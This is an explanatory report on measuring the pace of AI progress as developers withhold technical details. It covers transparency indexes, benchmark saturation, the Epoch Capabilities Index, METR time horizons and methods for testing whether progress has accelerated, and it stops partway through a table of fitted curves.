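# Measuring the pace of AI progress when developers stop publishing technical details

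## What developers no longer publish, and why it matters for measuring progress

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which the abilities of AI systems improve. Most attempts to measure it concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A few companies build the strongest ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France. Outsiders can't observe progress directly, so they rely on the models these companies release, the test scores they announce and what they publish about how they built the models. Since 2023 the leading companies have withheld most details of how they build their models, and some finished models now go only to selected customers. When less news comes out, progress may have slowed, or the companies may be disclosing less of it.

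### Models, parameters, compute and benchmarks

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, in a text. Developers train it by feeding text to a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce prediction errors. Those strengths are the model's parameters, or weights, and a model's size usually means the number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text; its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion and was trained on 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

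The architecture is the network's design, including how many layers it has, what each layer computes, and how much of the network processes each token. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the prediction. Knowing that a model is a transformer still leaves much of its design unknown. Some transformers use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so two models of equal size can cost very different amounts to train.

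That cost, counted in arithmetic operations, is the training compute. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. OpenAI's researchers set out the standard estimate in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes a prediction. Adjusting the parameters afterwards brings the total to three times that, so training costs about six operations per parameter per token:

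training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. The formula leaves out the attention mechanism, which typically accounted for less than a tenth of the total in models of that kind.

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge mass of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it for particular uses in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis guided by over 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A model's size and pre-training compute therefore explain less of its ability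 than they did in 2020, which makes them less reliable as the only measures of progress.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people test different models in the same way. A frontier model is one that scores higher than every earlier model on the measure in use. It helps to distinguish the public frontier, which is the best capability among models that outsiders can use or test on a given date, from the internal frontier, which is the best capability among all models that developers have on that date, released or not.

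### From GPT-3's appendix to the launch post

The GPT-3 paper listed the parameters, training tokens and total compute for each version of the model in an appendix, so any reader could recalculate the compute from the other two figures.

Three years later OpenAI stopped publishing the inputs. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI promised to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report did confirm that GPT-4 was a transformer-style model trained on public and licensed data and refined with human feedback.

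OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, so readers began to guess it. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared the same month as GPT-4, tried to estimate it from a performance curve that OpenAI had published. The 2020 scaling relations implied about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. The estimates fell to about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens for a design that uses only part of the network for each token, which the paper described as more realistic. The two parameter estimates differ by a factor of about fifteen, whereas the GPT-3 paper had stated that model's parameter count.

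In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole series and found that OpenAI published research-style reports only for GPT-3 and GPT-4. For GPT-4o and GPT-5 it published system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 it published launch posts and product pages, which list what kinds of input the model accepts, how much text it can handle and what it is good for. A parameter count is also less clearly defined for GPT-5, because OpenAI presents it as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them.

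Other companies besides OpenAI have withheld or delayed documentation. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report and that Google published the documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took the matter up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025 in a database curated by the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of them and made it open source for four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models.

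The same chapter of the *AI Index* contains the clearest example of how this distorts a measurement. Reported parameter counts climbed steeply until 2022 and have stayed near one trillion since. This plateau is poor evidence about model size, because the companies with the most expensive models had stopped reporting parameter counts, leaving the largest models out of the data. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute kept rising over the same years, though these are also imperfect, since some are inferred from benchmark scores.

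### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest attempt to quantify disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and several other universities. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many tasks, such as a language model or an image generator. The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. The indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour and compute), the model itself, and its distribution and effects. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two editions, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third.

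| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | the researchers, from public sources | original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | the companies, in reports to the researchers | same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | seven companies; the researchers for the other six | revised 100 | 40 | 95 |

The rise and fall in the averages are partly artefacts of how the researchers collected information, so they don't measure changes in openness alone. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to fill in a report instead of searching the web themselves, and companies disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators each that they had never made public. The public did gain new information, but it did so because the researchers had asked for it.

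The drop from 58 to 40 is not a like-for-like comparison either. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored 26, 32, 14 and 14. The exact average for all 13 companies was 40.69, but the other nine averaged about 49, so the four additions account for roughly half of the apparent fall. The 2025 edition also did not include Aleph Alpha or the BigCode project, two of the three top scorers of 2024.

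Some of the decline is still real. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's from 55 to 18, and OpenAI's by 14 points. Mistral's drop may partly reflect a change in who wrote its report. Mistral wrote its own in 2024 but left it to the researchers in 2025, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. (Anthropic also stopped writing its own, and lost only five points.) The clearest evidence is a small change at the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute (6.00 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Revisions to the criteria can't explain that omission. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

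No fourth edition seems to have followed. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (mid-October 2026) still treats the third as current, and the paper *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (November 2026) cites no later edition.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) provides newer evidence on models that anyone can download. It applied 24 of the index's pre-training indicators to 41 open releases from 17 model families, with a cut-off in late August 2026. Using the same criteria throughout removes the main difficulty with the index. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, disclosure fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 out of 24, while Llama's fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. Only two of the 41 releases met the full criterion for reporting final training compute,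 though some others gave partial figures such as hours of chip time. The sample is a selection, and the pairs are not always true successors, so the counts show only a tendency. Still, they suggest that open weights do not guarantee usable data on inputs. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, also found that documentation across 39 models covered 97% of its criteria on architecture and basic properties but only 11.5% of those on compute and energy.

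### What is still public, and the quarrel over the rest

According to the responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading developers still report scores on capability benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, and SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. But each company picks its own tests and often says little about its method. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions will seem more capable than it is.

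Developers publish much less about the inputs. The 2025 index found training data and training compute to be among the most opaque topics. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the indicators for basic model information, which include size and architecture. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) attributes the main gaps in evidence about how developers build these systems to a lack of public information, especially about systems that companies use internally and that outsiders neither use nor understand. The lack of information about internal systems is the most serious gap for measuring pace, because those systems make up the internal frontier.

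Companies' reasons for withholding details have changed little since GPT-4. Competition comes first, followed by safety and security, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* adds privacy. Bengio and colleagues grant that some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets and intellectual property. Critics dispute the competition argument most directly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) contends that openness about how companies collect data, and about their exclusive contracts for it, could strengthen competition by letting new firms into the market. It also points out that even the rough size of a training set would let outsiders estimate compute.

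The case for secrecy looks stronger for some items than for others. A rival can copy a recipe for training data. It is harder to see how a rival would use a figure for total training compute, although comparing that figure with a test score does reveal how efficiently a company trains. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies that do so score well across the index, so its example is weak evidence of how much the same openness would harm OpenAI or Google.

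### What counts as an advance

With inputs hidden, most accounts of the pace of AI progress rely on announcements. An announced advance is a public, dated claim that a system can do something no earlier announced system could, or can do something better than any of them. There are at least four ways to count these claims: by releases (new models that reach some group of users), records (times a model beats all earlier ones on a given benchmark), index points (the rise in a score that combines many benchmarks), or papers.

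How much progress an event represents depends on the unit used to measure it. *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite measure. This counts as one release and one record, but the gain in index points could be large or tiny, and the release may not have produced a paper.

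The choice of unit can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 12 points a year on some index, at a steady rate. If the company switches from quarterly releases to one a year, the public still sees a gain of 12 points a year, but with one release and one record instead of four of each. Someone who counts releases will report that the pace of progress has fallen by three quarters.

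### Four explanations of an apparent slowdown

If announced advances become rarer or smaller, the simplest explanation is a real slowdown, in which the internal frontier rises more slowly than before. This might happen because money, chips, data or good ideas run short. Outsiders cannot see the internal frontier, so they can only infer a real slowdown, and that inference is as strong as the case against the other explanations.

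Reduced disclosure is the second possibility. Companies publish less about how they build models, so any data series based on published details becomes sparser or levels off, regardless of how the models are changing. The stalled parameter counts are an example. Capability scores are less affected, because outsiders can test a released model without knowing its size.

Testing a model requires access to it, however, and companies may hold models back. The release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. A withheld model is one that is never released, or that only selected users receive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because it might help attackers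 find software weaknesses, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users in November 2026. A constant lag does not bias the measured rate of progress, because the public frontier follows the internal one some months later with the same slope. If the lag lengthens, the public frontier rises more slowly than the internal one.

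The benchmark itself may also be at fault. A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. If one model raises the top score from 60% to 90%, the next can add at most ten points, however much better it is. Bengio and colleagues warn that many common evaluations are outdated, narrow or contaminated (the test questions have appeared in the training data). An ageing test can therefore overstate progress because contamination inflates scores, or understate it because scores cannot rise past the maximum.

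Several of these causes can operate in the same year, and they can also hide a real slowdown. A company with finished models in reserve can keep releasing them while its research is stalled, and to outsiders it will seem to be progressing as fast as before.

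## Building a capability series that can be compared over time

A capability series is a list of dated scores on one common scale. Building one requires access to the models, but developers don't have to disclose the models' size, data or design. The hard part is keeping to one scale, because a test that could rank the models of 2020 is far too easy for those of 2026. A long series therefore has to join several tests, and a bad join can make progress appear to speed up or slow down when it didn't.

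### How single benchmarks fail

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI maintains, went from launch to saturation in 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems in July 2025, according to a September 2026 article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98% for the company's new flagship. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) had replaced the original test with a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The two scores therefore come from different versions of the test. A score of 98% on 43 problems also means the model missed only one, so later models can improve on it by at most one problem.

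Epoch has since started a new test. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes it as 68 significant problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. Models can't have memorised solutions that nobody had found, but scores on the new test don't continue the old series.

The software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified failed in a different way. Commenters in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at about 75% around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which seemed to leave 25 points of room for improvement. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI found faulty test cases that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or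 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the room for improvement in August 2025 was closer to nine points than 25. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, so a score above 84% could partly reflect memorization.

A score on old questions can mislead. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have been exposed to the old items, the new ones may be harder, or both, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed to the 61-point gap.

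### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Exam marks alone can't rank two pupils who sat papers of different difficulty. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, addresses this by using all the answers to estimate the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea to models and benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) set out the original method, with funding from Google DeepMind, whose models are in the index.

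Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty D and a slope a. The formula linking them is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models far below that level all score near 0% and those far above it near 100%, so the benchmark can distinguish only the models in between. The slope determines the width of this useful range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. At the recent frontier rate of roughly 14 points a year, models would cross ARC-AGI's useful range in about a year and WeirdML's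 in two and a half years. That agrees with Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

C, D and a can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted all the values together by least squares to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The missing scores do little harm as long as enough models have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks. For that reason, they left out any model with three scores or fewer.

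The fit also needs a fixed origin and unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves each C − D, and so each predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

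Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model. The fit allows each benchmark its own amount of noise, and Epoch reports the average of the range with a 90% interval. The intervals matter for deciding whether a new model has set a record. Epoch gives o1 a score of 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released three months later, 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). Since the intervals overlap, Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have been an advance on o1. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developer names or training compute, so a developer's silence about how it built a model cannot distort the index.

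### Three models and two tests

As a hypothetical example of what the fit does, models A, B and C, released a year apart, take an easy test and a hard one.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Fitted capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 18% | 0 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| C | 95% | 50% | 3 |

The easy test suggests steady progress, with gains of 23 and then 22 points. On the hard test the gains are 9 and 23 points, which looks like a speed-up of two and a half times. To reconcile them, rewrite the formula so that capability stands alone on a straight line:

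ln(score / (1 − score)) = a(C − D)

The left side is the log-odds of the score. If the easy test is given a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, as Ho and colleagues did with WinoGrande, each model's capability equals its log-odds on that test, which is 0 for A, about 1 for B and about 3 for C. On the hard test the log-odds are about −1.5, −1 and 0. They rise by half a unit for each unit of capability and reach zero at a capability of 3, so the hard test has a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 3. Progress between B and C was twice as fast as between A and B, which neither column of raw scores shows. Converting to an ECI-like scale with A at 130 and C at 150 would put B at about 136.7 and preserve that ratio.

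The example has six scores and seven unknowns, but choosing the scale fixes two of the unknowns, which leaves one spare score to check the fit. Suppose nobody ran A on the hard test or C on the easy one. B is then the only model with both scores, and the four remaining scores aren't enough to determine the five unknowns, including the hard test's slope. If that slope is 0.5, C is still at 3 and the pace doubled. A slope of 1 fits the four scores equally well but puts C at 2, which would mean progress was steady.

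Small errors also matter more near the ceiling. If C had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, its log-odds would be 0.53 higher, which is more than half the distance between A and B. Adding the same two points to A's 50% would raise its log-odds by 0.08.

### What the index can and cannot carry

A single number per model fits most benchmarks tolerably well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained on average 81% of the variation. SWE-bench Verified was an exception: the fit predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic tunes its models more for code. Models at the 2026 frontier are also uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on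 software engineering alone Astra trails by 164 to 167. The date of the latest record therefore depends on whether the reader cares about automated programming or mathematics.

Flaws in the benchmark scores carry over into the index. Developers can optimise for particular tests, and they may publish only their best scores. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI counters selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and adding results from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they are favourable to the developer. These checks don't address optimisation for the tests themselves, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of it. The choice of benchmarks also affects the weighting. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves would make its questions count double.

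Estimates are least reliable for the most capable models, where a change of pace would show first. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so its scores bunch on the flat lower part of the curve and the fit tends to overstate its difficulty. On old benchmarks, the best models already score close to the maximum. Epoch's current rule includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after normalisation. A model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would therefore have no ECI until someone ran it on harder ones.

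Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum essay *General capability* objects that the size of each step comes from the modelling assumptions, much as it does with IQ, where nobody has shown that the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal amounts of intelligence. The objection is sound, so a speed-up on the ECI shows only that the quantity a logistic curve extracts from these benchmarks is growing faster. The order of the models is less affected, because stretching or squeezing the scale without reversing it leaves their ranking unchanged.

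Finer data help with some of this. For a mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch used results on individual questions, as item response theory normally does, so that each question had its own difficulty and slope. For a second index, built from WeirdML, it first corrected for lucky guesses and for questions that no model can fully solve:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (highest possible score − guessing rate)

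After correcting for guessing, a raw score of 40% on a four-option test with no faulty questions becomes 20%, and any score of 25% or lower becomes zero. The general ECI works with whole benchmarks because many developers publish only averages.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a more tangible unit. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly software work, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. The standard calculation fits the same S-shaped curve as the ECI, but with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty:

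chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the model's horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%. The thread by tdo gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These are about two and a half doublings apart, which makes b about 0.56 and implies that GPT-5 would complete roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model reliably completes tasks shorter than two hours and fails at longer ones.

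The horizon and the ECI broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When the ECI launched, about five points on it corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. Both measures draw heavily on problems with checkable answers, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as at least 16 hours. The reason is again saturation. Suppose two models have horizons of 32 and 64 hours, and the longest available tasks take 16 hours. If their success rates fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, they would complete about 64% and 76% of those tasks. On ten such tasks, doubling the horizon would add only about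 one success, which could also result from luck or a single faulty task.

METR released a new suite on 20 November 2026. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks should raise the ceiling on what the suite can measure, but they also make more of the scale depend on estimates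 of how long people would take.

The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relation was close to a straight line. A tenfold gain from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer improving at a constant rate would appear to progress quickly through the range below 30 minutes and then slow down. Fithian suggests reading the horizon alongside a plot of this relation to see where equal multiples no longer represent equal progress.

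Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanically scored tests favour tidy problems, so horizons overstate the length of real research work a model can do. This is a strong objection to reading a 16-hour horizon as two days of a researcher's job. It is a weaker objection to using horizons to compare models, unless the gap between models' performance on tidy and messy work is changing, as Naam believes it is.

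### Linking old and new versions

When a laboratory replaces a test, the new version can shift or stretch the scale. In a shift, every model's horizon changes by the same proportion, such as coming out 50% longer on the new tasks. This produces a false jump at the changeover, which an analyst can remove by dividing the new results by 1.5, and the growth rate is the same on both sides. A stretch is worse because strong models gain proportionally more than weak ones, which changes the growth rate.

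When METR revised its task suite from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed (*Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026). METR later lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which would still leave GPT-5 at 171 minutes or more.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) plots new horizons against old ones, on logarithmic scales, for the seven models in its sample that have both. The slope would be 1 if the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, and above 1 if it had stretched the scale. Costa found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), which stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when he left out one model at a time. One doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A series that switched from old values to new ones at the changeover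 would show the doubling time falling from seven months to 5.8, even if the models were improving at the same rate as before.

The evidence for a stretch is moderate. The interval only just excludes 1, and Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact although they also contain errors. The sample is also very small, at seven models. Costa calculated that a comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is about 25%. To detect a 10% departure, he would need about 31 shared models with the same spread and noise. A laboratory that reruns only a handful of old models on its new suite can therefore miss a distortion as large as many of the disputed changes in pace.

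The answer can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With scores in log-odds, as the ECI formula uses them, the slope was 0.976, close to the 1 that a pure shift would give. It was 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with logarithms of the percentages. Costa treats the comparison as a stress test because MMLU-Pro changes both the questions and the answer options, and none of the three slopes is the single correct one. An analyst who reports a link therefore has to state which scale it uses.

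Costa's evidence comes from an audit of 62 systems, with a cut-off of 12 August 2026, which also found undisclosed training compute to be a serious gap. Of the audit's 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the results were as concentrated as if they had come from fewer than two equally large sources. Costa chose the sample, so these proportions don't describe all AI testing, but they show that many results can provide much less evidence than their number suggests. If METR's tasks favour one kind of model, all 52 time horizons can share that bias. Adding another METR result won't reveal it, but a second laboratory might if it tested the same models on different tasks.

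### Harness, effort and edition

A score can change even when the model and the test stay the same. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its working text. OpenAI reported the higher figure in its launch announcement.

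Both results are genuine, but only the Standard score belongs in a series that compares models under equal conditions. The adapted score shows what the model can do with tools made for it. Mixing the two would badly distort the series. In log-odds, the scores are about 0.5 and 6.9, a gap more than twice the distance between the weakest and strongest models in the invented example. ARC-AGI-3 would also look unsaturated by the Standard score and saturated by the adapted one.

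Many models let users choose how long they compute before answering. On one version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 57 with maximum effort and 43 with low effort. That 14-point gap is more than twice Astra's six-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the edition that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September. Astra scored 53 in that edition and tied for first place. On the older version 4.1.1, according to noze, it scored 61.2 and came fourth, behind three Anthropic models. A chart that joined 61.2 to 53 would show the frontier falling only because the index had changed.

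ECI scores also change, though usually by less. Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Anyone comparing scores should therefore take them all from a single download rather than combine values copied at different times.

### What to record for each data point

Most of these errors are easy to correct if whoever recorded the score also recorded where it came from. Costa asks for a similar record behind any dated forecast. For a capability series, the record should contain at least the following.

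| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model name and effort setting | Astra's index score ranged from 43 to 57 |
| Release date, test date and who had access | Placing the point on the public frontier requires all three |
| Benchmark version, or date of the index download | GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes between suites |
| Harness, tools and number of attempts | Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on one day |
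| Limits on tokens, time or money | A larger budget can raise the score of an unchanged model |
| Who ran the test and how they judged answers | Developers may publish only their best results |
| Score, interval and number of questions | On 43 problems, one answer is worth 2.3 points |
| Guessing rate and known faulty questions | They set the true floor and ceiling |
| Models shared with the previous version, and the fitted link | Without them a stretch looks like a change of pace |

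When a developer doesn't disclose the information for an entry, recording "unknown" is better than guessing, because later readers can then exclude the doubtful points and check whether the trend still holds.

The analyst must also state which models the series includes. In its 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch prepared each series in four ways, combining two choices of models with two methods of filling in daily values. It included either every model that beat all earlier ones or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It then either held the best score flat until the next record or drew a straight line between the two. Straight lines keep a burst of small releases from counting as faster progress merely because it adds more data points. But they also show the best public score rising on days when no new model came out, so they are better for measuring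 a trend than for dating an advance.

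## Testing whether the rate of progress has changed

The pace of progress is the slope of capability scores plotted against time. Scores are noisy, so any series contains stretches that look fast or slow. An analyst who claims the pace has changed has to show that two rates fit the data better than one, and that the result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of dates.

### The procedure

The analyst first decides which models and dates the series will cover, then chooses the curves to compare. One should be a single straight line, which represents no change, and the others should represent the kinds of change the analyst suspects. A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data more closely, so a closer fit isn't enough reason to choose it. Instead, the analyst fits each curve to the early part of the series and measures how well it predicts the later part. The analyst then repeats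 the exercise with other reasonable choices of models, dates and data preparation, and keeps only the conclusions that still hold.

The scores that Epoch AI published with its September 2026 trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can illustrate the prediction step. Five models set records between March 2023 and June 2024, from GPT-4 at 126.2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0. A straight line fitted to those five scores rises by 2.3 points a year. It predicts 129.2 for o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, and 129.8 for o1, released on 17 December. The two models scored 136.6 and 142.7, which is 7.4 and 12.9 points above the line. The usual summary of such errors, the square root of their average square, is 10.5 points here.

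The analyst then adds the two new models, refits the line and predicts the next six months. The slope is now 8.4 points a year, but the line is still 5.5 to 7.6 points too low for the next three records. If a straight line keeps underpredicting data it wasn't fitted to, progress has probably accelerated. Statisticians call this method expanding-window validation, because the data used for fitting grows at every step.

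### Epoch AI's study of April 2026

Epoch AI ran this kind of test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and Epoch's own indexes for mathematics and WeirdML V2. It prepared each series in the four ways already described. Two use one point per release, covering either all the record-setters or only the main numbered releases, and the other two use daily values.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each version. In the table, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first model, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

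| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | two separate straight lines | Reasoning models can start at a different level and improve at a different rate |
| Broken line | a straight line, with a bend if the data justify one | The rate changes on one date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but more and more gradually |
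| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite on a finite date |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

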